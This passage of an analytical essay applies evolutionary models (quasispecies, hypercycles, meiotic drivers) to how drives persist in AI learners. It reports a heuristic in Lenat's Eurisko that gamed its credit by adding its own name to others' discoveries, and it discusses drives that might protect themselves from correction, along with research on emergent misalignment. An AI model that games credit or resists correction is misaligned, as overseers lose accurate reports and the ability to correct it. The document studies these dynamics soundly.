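Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, repeated the contests with the same 12 pairs, whose strains had evolved at 0.5 and 2 mutations per genome. Slower strains could still win, but the crossover depended on the starting conditions. The original experiment gave each program a random starting priority and reused these priorities in every contest between a given pair. When Comas and colleagues drew new priorities for each contest, the average crossover rose from 1.39 to 2.05 mutations per genome, and one pair showed no clear pattern. They doubted that the effect would occur in natural virus populations, because RNA viruses usually have about one mutation per genome or fewer.

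Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, used drugs to raise the mutation rate and compared two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock. Population A multiplied faster, but fitness varied 30 times as much among its clones as among those of population B. Sequencing showed that B carried about twice as many mutations as A. This ruled out a lower mutation rate as the reason for B's uniformity and left the other possible explanation, that B's mutations did less harm.

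Without a drug, A won the competition. With the mutagen 5-fluorouracil, B did steadily better as the dose rose and won above about 30 micrograms per millilitre. A second mutagen also favoured B at higher doses. Sanjuán and colleagues then passed 24 lineages of each population through the smallest possible population size, so that selection could hardly remove harmful mutations, and A lost more fitness than B. They estimated that an average harmful mutation reduced fitness by about 44 percent in A and 6 percent in B, and found no significant difference in how often such mutations arose.

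An experiment on viroids, plant pathogens made of small RNA molecules, gave a similar result. According to *On the possible role of robustness in the evolution of infectious diseases*, a fragile viroid beat a robust one in ordinary plants, but the robust one did better under ultraviolet light, which causes mutations.

However, fast mutation does not always favor robust types. In the simulations of *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, populations on steep peaks beat those on flat ones in every pairing except one, where the steep population was very close to its error threshold. Robustness should therefore help a drive mainly when revision is fast enough to bring drives with higher payoffs close to their error thresholds.

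### How robustness spreads without an advantage in growth

Plain care beats precise care because it tolerates revision, but robustness can also increase among equally fit habits. Klug, Park and Krug (2019), in *Recombination and mutational robustness in neutral fitness landscapes*, describe neutral networks, which are sets of equally fit types connected by single mutations. They credit Erik van Nimwegen and colleagues, and separately Erich Bornberg-Bauer and Hue Sun Chan, with showing that selection concentrates a population in the more robust regions of such a network.

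Suppose a care habit has two parts, each with two versions. Three of the four combinations work equally well, and the fourth fails completely. One of the working combinations, the central one, still works after a change to either part. Each of the other two fails after one of its two possible changes.

Start with a third of the habits in each working combination, and let one part change in 10 percent of habits per update.

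1. The central combination loses 3.3 percentage points to the other two and gains 3.3 from them, so it stays the same size.
2. Each of the others loses 3.3 points, half of them to the central combination and half to failure. It gains only 1.7 in return.
3. Once the failed habits disappear, the central combination has 34.5 percent of the total.

This continues until the central combination has 41 percent and the others have 29 percent each. The chance that a revision is harmless rises from 67 to 71 percent, even though the central combination never earns more than the others. Klug and colleagues found that recombination greatly strengthens the effect, which would matter for an agent that mixes the contents of its notes.

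The shift towards robustness needs a varied population. Klug and Krug (2022), in *Conflicting effects of recombination on the evolvability and robustness*, explain that when mutations are so rare that only one type is present at a time, the population wanders through the network and spends equal time on every type. *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007) describes a similar theoretical prediction for proteins, that robustness depends on how varied the population is. A drive should therefore move towards robust versions if it consists of many separate habits, but not if it exists as a single unit.

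*Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* reports a similar trend in a population of neural networks that copy themselves. Lethal mutations became rarer during the experiment, while neutral and slightly harmful ones became more common. The paper attributes this to survival of the flattest.

### Flat minima in a single network

Ordinary training adjusts a single network, so there is no population of copies that could shift towards the robust versions. Noise can still favour robust solutions, because a wide valley in the loss contains more settings of the weights than a narrow one.

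The trial-and-error procedure of Whitelam and colleagues, described earlier, makes this easy to calculate. In the long run, it visits each setting of the weights with a frequency proportional to exp(−β × loss), where a low β means it often accepts changes that increase the loss. The time it spends in a valley is roughly proportional to exp(−β × lowest loss) / √h, where h is the curvature, or how quickly the slope steepens away from the bottom.

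Suppose a narrow valley has a lowest loss of 0 and a curvature of 100, and a wide one has a lowest loss of 0.1 and a curvature of 1. The wide valley is ten times as wide, and with β at 10 the procedure spends about 79 percent of its time there despite the higher loss. With β at 100, it spends nearly all its time in the narrow valley. It divides its time equally between the two at a β of about 23. Noise has the same role here as the revision rate does for precise and plain care. Networks have many weights, and a valley that is ten times as wide in each of three directions holds a thousand times as many settings.

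Gradient descent avoids narrow valleys even without noise. Each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh, where η ("eta") is the step size and h is the curvature. If ηh is above 2, the distance grows with every step and the network leaves the valley. With a step size of 0.1, the network cannot settle where the curvature is above 20.

Nitish Keskar and colleagues reported in 2017 that networks trained on large batches of data, which make updates less noisy, tended to end in sharper valleys than those trained on small batches, and did worse on new data. Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected the same year that common measures of flatness depend on how a network's parameters represent its function. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct value of ab is 1. The settings a = 1, b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 behave identically, but with a loss of ½(ab −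 1)², the greatest curvature is 2 at the first setting and about 100 at the second.

So curvature alone cannot determine how well a network does on new data. But it affects how easily further training changes the network, because training moves the stored numbers. Adding 0.05 to both numbers raises the product to 1.10 at the first setting and to 1.51 at the second. Two agents with identical drives could therefore differ in how robust those drives are, and observing their behaviour before further training would not reveal the difference.

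### Dispositions under fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, gives the most direct evidence on how stable learned dispositions are. Much recent work concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of harmful data, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found emergent misalignment under many conditions, including reinforcement learning.

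A broad disposition may spread so readily because it is easier to learn than a narrow one. Anna Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that general misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task, and reported that it also withstood perturbation better, which would fit a flat minimum. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the learning schedule to look for solutions that fitted the harmful data equally well but left the model better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong examples, but a search over schedules can easily miss such a solution. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for the broad effect as still contested.

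The disposition may also be less uniform than "broad" suggests. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned several models on harmful advice or insecure code and scored their answers to 822 other prompts. Answers tended to be less harmful the further a prompt lay from the training data in the original model's internal representation, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 model-dataset combinations. The correlations were calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer of each model that gave the best result, so the link for a single prompt is probably weaker. Rewriting the same content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the misalignment rate by about half on average.

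Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested whether such a disposition lasts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They checked the model throughout by collecting 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and having another model judge them. About 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, which then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

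The disposition's apparent resistance to revision came mostly from the data, in which the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports a more general kind of persistence. When further training disturbs a model, it tends to keep the patterns it learned in pre-training, its first and largest stage of training, and to lose those it learned from the much smaller alignment data. The effect grew with model size and the amount of pre-training data. The theory assumes a particular distribution of the data, and the experiments did not cover the whole course of pre-training and alignment.

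In this account, the amount of data behind a disposition determines how much it changes. A disposition from pre-training could therefore have a low revision rate without doing anything to lower it.

### Telling robustness from protection

Suppose two drives both have a growth of 1.3. One prevents half of its revisions, while half of the other's revisions are harmless. At every revision rate u, both have a replacement rate of 1.3(1 − u/2), so their shares follow the same path. An investigator who saw only the shares could not tell the drives apart, no matter how long the record was.

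The difference appears in the content of the drives. These are the predictions for a revision rate of 0.3:

| Observation | Robust drive | Protected drive |
|---|---|---|
| Balance share | 35% | 35% |
| Habits that change in one update | 30% | 15% |
| Surviving habits with no change in 20 updates | 2% | 100% |
| Habits that still work after the investigator changes them directly | 50% | 0% |

Protection lowers a drive's revision rate, while robustness leaves it unchanged. Sanjuán and colleagues used the same distinction when they sequenced their viruses. A population that lasts by mutating less should carry fewer mutations, and theirs carried more. For an agent with written notes, an investigator could estimate the revision rate by comparing successive versions of each note. Persistence alone does not show that a drive is protected. The values that survived 100 changes in *When LLMs Modify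 Themselves* could be robust or protected, or the changes may have had little bearing on them.

A protected drive keeps its original aim, whereas a robust drive keeps earning reward while its content changes. After 20 updates in this example, almost none of the robust drive's habits are in their original form. If some harmless revisions keep the outward behaviour but alter the purpose, the drive could hold a steady share of control while its aim changes completely.

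A protected drive must have a low revision rate, but a low rate doesn't prove protection, because it may have a cause outside the drive, such as the large amount of data used in pre-training. There must also be evidence that the drive's own behaviour lowers the rate. One test is to train two copies of the agent, one on data that its behaviour helps to select and one on a dataset fixed in advance. A drive that protects itself by steering the agent away from correction should resist revision in the first copy but not in the second. Li and colleagues and Rao and colleagues both trained on fixed datasets, so their experiments could not have detected this kind of protection.

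## Coalitions of drives that reinforce each other

A drive that is neither protected nor robust can still last if another drive keeps leading the agent into situations where the first one earns reward. Suppose the workshop robot's curiosity takes it into unfamiliar rooms, where it often finds old glass parts. Handling these carefully earns high reward, so care's share of control grows. The supervisor sends a careful robot to more unfamiliar rooms, where exploring earns high reward, so curiosity's share grows too. Each drive therefore grows faster when the other has a larger share.

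The standard model of such a coalition is the hypercycle, which comes from research on the origin of life. Eigen introduced it in 1971, and he and Schuster developed it from 1977 onwards. A hypercycle is a ring of self-copying molecules in which each member speeds up the copying of the next, and the last speeds up the copying of the first. Szostak, Wasik and Blazewicz (2016), in *Hypercycle*, describe it as a special case of the replicator equation, so it can also be applied to drives' shares of control.

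### The equation of a ring

In the simplest version, a member's growth is proportional to the share of the member before it:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (kᵢxᵢ₋₁ − φ)

The coupling kᵢ sets how strongly member i benefits from its predecessor, and φ is again the average growth. The first member's predecessor is the last one in the ring.

Take two drives with the same coupling k, where care has a share x and curiosity has 1 − x.

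1. Care grows at a rate of k(1 − x), and curiosity at a rate of kx.
2. The average growth is x · k(1 − x) + (1 − x) · kx, or 2kx(1 − x).
3. Care's share therefore changes at a rate of kx(1 − x)(1 − 2x).

This rate is positive when care has less than half of the control and negative when it has more, so the two drives settle at equal shares, where the average growth is k/2.

When couplings are unequal, the more helpful drive ends up with less control. *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems* (2017) gives the equilibrium for a ring of three, in which each member's share is inversely proportional to the coupling it provides. The same holds for two drives. If curiosity helps care with a coupling of 3 and care helps curiosity with a coupling of 1, curiosity settles at 25 percent of control and care at 75 percent.

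A ring of n members with equal couplings k has an equilibrium at which each member has a share of 1/n and the average growth is k/n. According to *Dynamics of Small Autocatalytic Reaction Network II*, this equilibrium is stable for two, three or four members. With five or more, the shares cycle indefinitely.

To see why, suppose the members are evenly spaced around a circle and their shares are slightly unequal, highest at one member and lowest on the opposite side. In a ring of three, the predecessor of the highest member has a below-average share, so the highest member grows slowly and falls back. In a ring of five, the predecessor is only 72 degrees away and its share is still above average, so the highest member rises further. A ring of four is the borderline case, and smaller effects not included here make it stable. The size limit depends on how the members help each other. *Mathematical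 Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) shows that if a member's growth depends on the product of the two shares before it, a ring of five is stable but a ring of seven is not.

These results hold for the equation, and applying them to drives is conjecture. For them to apply, care's growth would have to be roughly proportional to curiosity's share, which is plausible if the agent finds all the glass parts through curiosity and less plausible if ordinary orders bring some in. The learning rule would also have to produce replicator dynamics, and each drive would have to consist of many separate habits.

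Chemists have not produced a hypercycle, according to Szostak and colleagues. The closest attempt they describe is a 2012 experiment by Nilesh Vaidya and colleagues, who mixed RNA fragments that assembled only their own kind with fragments that helped one another assemble. The selfish fragments grew faster when the two kinds were kept apart, but the cooperating fragments did better in the mixture. The cooperating fragments formed a network, but it lacked the ring of self-copying members that defines a hypercycle.

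### How much a ring can hold

The error threshold limited a single drive to 40 components in the previous examples. Three drives of 30 components would hold 90 between them, but if they only compete, the most rewarding one displaces the other two. They can coexist if each reinforces the next in a ring, because a drive that gains share then helps the next one grow. Eigen and Schuster, who wanted a way around the error threshold, concluded in *The Hypercycle* (1978) that this was the only arrangement among the networks they studied that kept the information stable.

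The gain has a limit of its own, which Silvestre and Fontanari (2008), in *The information capacity of hypercycles*, calculated. In their model, members of the ring grow no faster than the background except for the help they receive. Let Q be the chance that a copy is intact, K the coupling relative to the background's growth, and x the share of each of the n members. At balance, the rate at which a member makes intact copies equals the average growth:

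Q(1 + Kx) = 1 + nKx²

This equation has a solution only if n is at most KQ²/(4(1 − Q)). Longer drives have a lower Q, so a ring can hold fewer of them. With a 1 percent chance of revision per component and a K of 10, the limits are:

| Components in each drive | Most drives in the ring | Components in total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46 | 230 |
| 10 | 21 | 210 |
| 20 | 9 | 180 |
| 36 | 4 | 144 |

The total cannot exceed 250, however short the drives are. Silvestre and Fontanari checked the formula numerically for oscillating rings but had no proof for them. They also count these rings as viable even though some members nearly disappear, so the last row is the most realistic.

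A K of 10 is also generous, because a drive would then grow 11 times as fast as the background if its helper had all the control. With a K of 2, a ring of four can hold only 10 components per drive, or 40 in total, which is no more than the single drive with an advantage of 1.5 can hold. In the model, errors affect only new copies, but learning can also revise existing habits, which would lower the limits further.

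A ring also fails more abruptly than a single drive, whose balance share shrinks smoothly to zero as revision gets faster. With a K of 10, two coupled drives of 54 components each would together keep about a third of the control, but two of 55 would disappear. Slowing revision would not bring them back, because a ring cannot grow from a very small share. Even with 10 components each, two drives that start with equal shares each need more than about 1 percent of control to grow. *Field theory of molecular cooperators* (2015) finds the same kind of threshold in a simple model of two cooperating molecules.

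### Why an established coalition is hard to displace

A ring of mutually reinforcing drives grows faster when it holds a larger share. If two drives with coupling k hold a combined share C, split equally, each grows at a rate of kC/2. A ring whose share is close to 1 therefore grows at nearly k/2, while a rare one hardly grows at all, even if its coupling is strong.

Suppose care and curiosity have a coupling of 1 and 99 percent of control, and three different rivals each try to displace them from a share of 1 percent:

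| Rival | Growth of the rival | Growth of the established ring | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another pair with a coupling of 10 | 0.05 | 0.495 | The rival disappears |
| One drive with a fixed growth of 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.495 | The rival disappears |
| One drive with a fixed growth of 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.495 | The rival takes over |

The rival pair would have an average growth of 5 if it took over, ten times that of the established pair, but it needs about 9 percent of control before it can spread. The drive with a fixed growth of 0.4 would need 20 percent. The drive with a growth of 0.6 spreads from any share, and its lead widens as it spreads because the established pair grows more slowly as it loses control.

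Szostak and colleagues call this "once-for-ever" selection, and report that Eigen and Schuster used it to explain why all life shares one genetic code. In a learner, rewarding a better pair of drives may therefore achieve nothing if both start out rare. A supervisor could instead reward a single drive strongly enough to beat k/2, or break one of the links, for example by no longer sending the careful robot to unfamiliar rooms. Curiosity would then lose its extra growth, and care would lose the glass parts that curiosity finds.

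The same threshold makes it hard for a coalition to form. In *Formation and Destruction of Autocatalytic Sets in an Evolving Network Model*, instabilities kept large structured networks from forming when the populations followed the replicator equation. A coalition is probably more likely to develop between drives that each earn enough reward on their own to become common first.

### Parasites, short circuits and lost members

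A parasite is a replicator that receives help from a member of the ring and gives none back. Suppose the robot acquires a hoarding drive, which takes the glass parts that curiosity finds and stacks them by the robot's charging bay. Hoarding earns 1.2 per part and care earns 1, but unlike care, hoarding never leads the supervisor to send the robot anywhere new. Both depend on curiosity in the same way, so hoarding outgrows care whatever curiosity's share is. As care declines, curiosity loses its help and declines too, until hoarding controls the robot and the robot no longer finds any glass parts.

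Eigen and Schuster thought that the ring's accelerating growth would protect it from parasites. John Maynard Smith objected in 1979 that helping another molecule to copy itself is altruistic, so selection will not maintain it. In a well-mixed population, the parasite always wins if it receives more help than the ring's own members do, according to the simulation site Complexity Explorables. If hoarding earned 0.8 per part, it would disappear. But Hogeweg's 2025 lecture slides, *Prebiotic evolution*, emphasise that selection keeps favouring variants that receive more help and does not favour those that give it. A strong enough parasite is therefore likely to appear eventually.

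A short circuit forms when a member of a ring starts to help a drive beyond the next one. If the first drive in a ring of five starts to help the fourth, the first, fourth and fifth form a ring of three that doesn't depend on the second and third. The shorter ring has an average growth of k/3 instead of k/5, so it tends to win, and the agent loses whatever the second and third drives contained. *Prebiotic replicase evolution in a surface-bound metabolic system* reports that parasites and short circuits both ruin coexistence in a hypercycle.

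Losing one member for any other reason also breaks the ring. Szilágyi, Zachar and colleagues (2017), in *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World*, consider rings of five or more members unstable because oscillations bring some members close to zero. With an effective sample of 100, a drive whose share falls below 1 percent averages less than one habit per sample, so chance can easily remove it.

A drive may also lose some control by helping another. The robot does not explore while it handles a glass part, so curiosity loses some control each time it helps care. Boerlijst and Hogeweg (1995) added such losses to the model in *Attractors and Spatial Patterns in Hypercycles with Negative Interactions*. When the losses outweighed the help, a ring of four split into two alternating pairs, and one pair suppressed the other.

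### Waves and compartments

Both of the main remedies limit which members can interact. In 1991 Maarten Boerlijst and Paulien Hogeweg simulated hypercycles on a surface where molecules interact only with their neighbours. Rings of five or more members formed rotating spiral waves, produced by the same oscillations that endanger a long ring in a well-mixed population. In the long run all the molecules descended from those near the centre of a spiral, so a parasite that appeared further out could not take over.

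The protection fails if the parasite appears near the centre of a spiral. New members, too, can last only if they appear there. Szostak and colleagues add that spirals rotate more slowly as rings get longer. Faster spirals take over the territory of slower ones, so selection favours shorter rings, which hold less information. Most of this work tested single invasions. Hogeweg (2025) concludes in a second set of slides, *Eco-evolutionary dynamics*, that the spirals are vulnerable to continuing mutation and that hypercycles do not solve the error-threshold problem even in spatial models.

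In 1987, Eörs Szathmáry and László Demeter proposed the other remedy, the stochastic corrector model. Small groups of molecules grow inside compartments, which divide when full and share out their contents at random. Compartments with a good mixture grow faster. Suppose a compartment holds two helpful molecules and six parasites, and splits into two halves of four. In about 43 percent of divisions, one half receives both helpful molecules and so has an even mixture. Selection between compartments then favours that half, although parasites grow faster than helpful molecules inside every compartment.

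In simulations that Szostak and colleagues describe, compartments kept competing molecules together without a hypercycle, and a hypercycle inside a compartment was more sensitive to harmful mutations than a simple package of genes. But packages are still subject to the error threshold, since Silvestre and Fontanari had found earlier that the total content of a package also approaches a fixed limit. The number of molecule types is limited too. In the simulations of *The dynamics of prebiotic take-off*, a system that started from a random pool of molecules survived with three to five types and failed with more.

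Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2009), in *Multilevel Selection in Models of Prebiotic Evolution II*, compared the two remedies using the same molecules, one that copies others and a parasite that cannot. In a well-mixed population, the parasites became more harmful until both molecules died out. Both survived on a surface and in compartments, where the parasites also came to spend more time folded into a shape that could not be copied. This left more copying capacity for the useful molecule.

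### What could play these parts inside one learner

A learner has something like spatial structure if each habit belongs to a particular situation. Suppose a robot's curiosity habits in the east wing find parts only for its care habits there. A hoarding habit that arose in the east wing would ruin the coalition there but leave the west wing alone. The east wing could fully recover only if habits spread back from the west wing, as they might when the robot generalises between wings, but generalising could just as easily spread the hoarding. Nobody appears to have tested whether anything like a wave forms in a trained network.

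Compartments require groups of drives that succeed or fail together. Modules in a network could meet this requirement if reinforcement acted mainly on which module handles a job, but modules do not divide, so they lack the random division that keeps producing good mixtures. An agent with written notes could do better by keeping many small sets of notes, using one set per day, copying the sets that did well, and splitting each copy at random, though a developer would have to build this deliberately. An agent that keeps all its notes in one file is closer to the well-mixed population in which parasites win.

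Many reinforcement learners also have a safeguard that molecules lack, because they credit an action with later rewards, multiplied by, for example, 0.9 for each step of delay. Care would then get some credit for the unfamiliar rooms it opens up, so reinforcement would favour giving help as well as receiving it. Suppose each carefully handled part leads to a visit with a reward of 1. If the visit comes ten jobs later, care's credit for it is about 0.35, which outweighs hoarding's lead of 0.2. If it comes twenty jobs later, the credit is only about 0.12 and hoarding displaces care. Curiosity would still survive, because the learner also credits it with the reward that hoarding earns from the parts curiosity finds.

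## Self-serving drives and the lesson of selfish genes

The hoarding drive in the last section depended on glass parts that curiosity had found, but it earned its own reward by stacking them. A drive could also spread by taking credit for what other drives earned, even if it lowered the total reward. Similarly, a gene can spread through a population while harming the animals that carry it.

### How a harmful gene spreads

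Most animals have two copies of each gene and pass one to each offspring. Meiosis, the cell division that produces sperm and eggs, normally gives both copies an equal chance. A gene can then spread only by helping its carriers leave more offspring. A meiotic driver, however, gets into more than half of a carrier's offspring. Ågren and Clark (2018), in *Selfish genetic elements*, place drivers in a wider class of genetic segments that increase their own transmission at the expense of other genes, whether or not this harms the organism. "Selfish" refers to this effect and implies no motive.

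Suppose a rare driver reaches a fraction k of its carriers' offspring and reduces their fitness by a cost c.

1. In a stable population the average animal has two offspring, so a carrier has 2(1 − c).
2. While the driver is rare, a carrier has one copy and nearly always mates with a non-carrier. The number of its offspring that inherit the driver is therefore 2k(1 − c).
3. The driver grows if 2k(1 − c) is above 1.

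With k at 0.9, a driver that reduces its carriers' fitness by 30 percent grows by a factor of 1.26 per generation. If it halves their fitness, the factor is 0.9 and the driver dies out. The break-even reduction is 44 percent. With fair meiosis, k is 0.5, and any reduction in fitness makes the driver decline.

Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, derive the same condition and show that a driver that meets it spreads to fixation. In their equation, fixation is stable however much the driver lowers fitness. The driver that halves its carriers' fitness dies out when it is rare, but it would take over if it made up more than 20 percent of the copies. Once every animal has two copies, no other allele remains for the driver to displace. The population's fitness is still reduced, and no gene benefits.

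### Two drivers in nature

The t haplotype is a variant of a long stretch of chromosome 17 in house mice. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* measured its transmission in laboratory crosses. When the father carried one copy and the mother none, 89.7 percent of 175 pups inherited it. When only the mother carried it, the figure was 51.8 percent of 203 pups, which does not differ significantly from half. The highest recorded transmission rates for males are about 99 percent, according to *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*. A carrier male makes equal numbers of sperm with and without the haplotype, but a poison impairs the tails of the sperm without it, while the sperm with it have an antidote.

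Because the haplotype drives only in males, its average k is about 0.7, and the break-even fitness loss falls from 44 to 29 percent. Most versions also kill any mouse that inherits two copies. If those deaths were the only harm and mice mated at random, the fraction of adults carrying the haplotype would settle at 1 − √(1/k − 1), where k is the rate in males, or 67 percent when k is 0.9. Yet *Two isoforms of the RAC-specific guanine nucleotide exchange factor TIAM2 act oppositely* reports the haplotype in only about 10 percent of wild mice, so something else must keep it rare. One possible reason is that females often mate with several males, and a male carrier has only about half as many working sperm to compete with.

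The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has a driver called Segregation Distorter on its second chromosome. Males with one copy pass it to nearly all their offspring, according to *Large-Scale Selective Sweep among Segregation Distorter Chromosomes in African Populations*. The driver kills sperm whose second chromosome contains a long block of repeated DNA named Responder. *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* explains that only chromosomes with more than 100 repeats are vulnerable. The mechanism is still uncertain, although Edvalson, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation Distorter*, link it to RNA made from the repeats.

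Both drivers depend on linkage, the tendency of neighbouring genes to pass to offspring together. If shuffling put Segregation Distorter on a chromosome with a long Responder block, it would destroy the sperm that carry it. The killer gene, a gene that enhances it and a resistant Responder all sit close together near the middle of the chromosome. In the t haplotype, four reversed segments block nearly all shuffling, so the poison and the antidote stay together.

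### The parliament of genes

In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh argued that the rest of the genome can suppress a selfish gene. Such a gene lowers the fitness of most other genes in the organism, so a gene that suppresses it will tend to spread. The other genes are also far more numerous, so a suppressor is likely to arise among them. Leigh called this the parliament of genes. According to Scott and West, he supported the argument with a model of a gene that distorts the sex ratio.

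Linkage determines which genes would gain from suppressing the driver. When the driver has a k of 0.9 and a cost of 0.3, a gene on another chromosome still reaches only half of a carrier's offspring. It has no advantage to offset the cost, so its copies in carriers fall by 30 percent per generation. A gene right beside the driver shares its advantage, and its copies rise by 26 percent. Genes gain from the distortion if shuffling separates them from the driver in less than about 23 percent of sperm and eggs. Leigh called these genes the cabal and all the others the commonwealth. The t haplotype's cabal is large because hundreds of genes are inherited with it, as Kelemen, Elkrewi and colleagues (2022) note in *Novel patterns of expression and recruitment of new genes on the t-haplotype*.

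Scott and West worked out when a suppressor of a selfish gene spreads. Suppose the selfish gene has reached fixation and reduces each animal's fitness by a fraction c, while an unlinked suppressor reduces its carriers' fitness by a fraction s. A rare suppressor's frequency then changes by a factor of (1 − s)/(1 − c) per generation, so it spreads whenever s is smaller than c. With s at 0.05 and c at 0.3, the factor is 1.36. As the suppressor spreads, the selfish gene loses its advantage and disappears. If the suppressor is active even in animals without the selfish gene, the selfish gene instead becomes neutral and can remain in the population without any effect.

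Weak distortion survives because suppressing it would reduce the animal's fitness more than the distortion does. But a stronger version of a selfish gene usually displaces a weaker one. In one of Scott and West's examples, a gene of strength d (between 0 and 1) gains a transmission advantage of d and reduces the animal's fitness by d/2, while suppression reduces fitness by 0.1. A gene weaker than 0.2 escapes suppression, but selection keeps favouring stronger versions until d is close to 1, and suppressors begin to spread long before that.

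New selfish genes keep arising, so some distortion remains while each one waits for its suppressor. Scott and West's formula for the average, when suppression pays, is

average distortion = d × θ/(1 − θ) × (rate of new distorters ÷ rate of new suppressors)

where θ ("theta", here not the degree of protection) is the cabal's fraction of the genome and the rates are per gene. They estimate θ at about 4 percent for the genes that favour a female-biased sex ratio in women, and 0.1 percent for the fruit fly's Y chromosome. With equal rates, a d of 0.6 and a θ of 4 percent, the average distortion is 0.025. The size of the genome and its overall mutation rate have no effect, because they speed up both sides equally.

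The best evidence comes from X-chromosome genes that bias the sex ratio in fruit flies. Scott and West report that populations of *Drosophila simulans* with stronger distortion also have stronger suppression, and that suppressors evolved in laboratory populations of two species. Crosses between species can reveal distorters that suppressors had hidden. In another case, a suppressor went from rare to fixed in about five generations.

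Scott and West limit their claim to genes that gain by changing a trait of the organism, such as its sex ratio. They exclude Segregation Distorter, which gains by disabling rival sperm. Suppressors still evolve against it, and *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* attributes its failure to spread in one natural population to them. Segregation Distorter remains in most populations worldwide at frequencies below 10 percent.

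Other drivers persist for very long periods. The t haplotype may be 1.5 to 2 million years old. *Ancient gene drives* calls this persistence a paradox, since a driver should either reach fixation or lose to suppressors. A driver in a region with little shuffling should also accumulate harmful mutations that eventually eliminate it. The known cases are also a biased sample, because a driver that did not harm its carriers would reach fixation so quickly that biologists would probably never see it spread. Even so, Larracuente, Gould and Dyer (2026), in *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements*, write that biologists once considered selfish elements oddities and now find them across the tree of life.

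Some genes are active only when they come from the mother and others only when they come from the father, and the two sets can favour different behaviour towards relatives. The evolutionary biologist David Haig suggests that some of a person's inner conflicts may reflect this genetic conflict. His suggestion is speculative as psychology, and genes with opposing effects need not correspond to separate drives.

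### Capturing credit

The arithmetic of a meiotic driver also applies to a learner if several drives shape each job and a rule divides the credit among them. Suppose two drives shape each of the workshop robot's jobs and normally split the credit equally, and each drive grows in proportion to its credit. A grabbing drive lowers a job's reward by 30 percent but takes 90 percent of the credit. While it is rare, its partner is nearly always an ordinary drive, so it receives 0.63 of a normal reward instead of 0.5 and grows 1.26 times as fast. Once it has taken over, both drives on every job are grabbers, so they split the credit evenly and the robot earns 30 percent less.

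A real program produced something similar around 1980. Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built at Stanford, searched for new concepts and for heuristics, or rules of thumb, that would help it find more. Its record for each one included a creator and a "worth" of up to 1,000, which reflected past usefulness. Other things being equal, the program favored heuristics with a higher worth. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes one of the first heuristics that the program wrote, H59, which soon reached a worth of 999. Lenat monitored it and found that it waited for conjectures of high worth and added its own name to the list of their discoverers. According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), it did nothing else of use.

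Nothing in H59 represented a goal of gaining worth. The program varied its own rules and produced one that raised its own score under the scoring system. Lenat reports H59's score but not how much running time it took from other heuristics, or whether the program copied it. The case therefore shows that H59 captured credit, but not that it took over.

In Holland's classifier systems, the populations of if-then rules described earlier, a rule can capture credit without any false record. In the original design, a rule gives up a bid to act, and the bid goes to the rules whose messages triggered the action. Reward from outside goes to the rules that are active when it arrives. Neither step checks whether a rule contributed anything.

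Suppose rule A posts the message "fragile" when a part is glass. Rule B reads the message, slows the arm, and passes 6 units of credit to whichever rule posted it. A freeloading rule, F, posts "fragile" for every part.

- On glass jobs, A and F split the payment and receive 3 each. A pays 4 to act and F pays only 1, because general rules bid less in many versions. A loses 1 and F gains 2.
- On metal jobs, F collects the whole 6, although slowing down wastes time.

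The genetic algorithm copies strong rules, so F spreads while A dies out. B gains less strength because it slows the robot for no reason, and it passes less back to F, so F may eventually lose its source of strength too. By then the only rule that could detect glass may be gone.

### A credit rule that no drive can bend

Fair meiosis, when it works, prevents a gene from changing its own odds and makes its success depend on how well the whole organism does. Lenat's remedy for H59 copied part of this. Eurisko's heuristics had full access to its code, including any ordinary safeguard, so he put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not modify it. This would stop a rule that falsifies its record, but not F, which falsifies nothing, because protecting credit from tampering does not ensure that it goes to the right drive.

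The closest counterpart of fair meiosis would give equal credit to every drive that shapes a job and prevent the drives from influencing how credit is calculated. A drive that lowers reward by 30 percent would then have a growth factor of 0.7 while rare, and would disappear. A useless drive, however, would do as well as the drives it acts alongside. Suppose care raises a job's reward from 1 to 1.2, and a useless drive always acts alongside it. Both average 1.2. If the robot instead assigns the useless drive to jobs at random, and care is present on half of them, the useless drive averages 1.1 and falls behind. Shuffling genes has the same effect because it tests each gene in many combinations.

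Another rule would credit each drive with the reward on the job minus the reward the robot would have earned without that drive. A passenger then receives no credit. But the learner has to estimate a reward it never observed, and the rule can misjudge drives that work together. If either of two care habits is enough to prevent a breakage, removing one changes nothing, so neither receives credit. If both are necessary, each receives credit for the whole benefit.

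Policy gradient learning in a neural network comes fairly close to a credit rule that no drive can manipulate. The training code calculates how much each weight affected the probability of the chosen action and scales the change by the reward. A part of the network that had no effect on that probability gets no credit for the action. The calculation runs outside the network, so no drive can enter its own name to get credit, as H59 did, unless the agent can access the training code.

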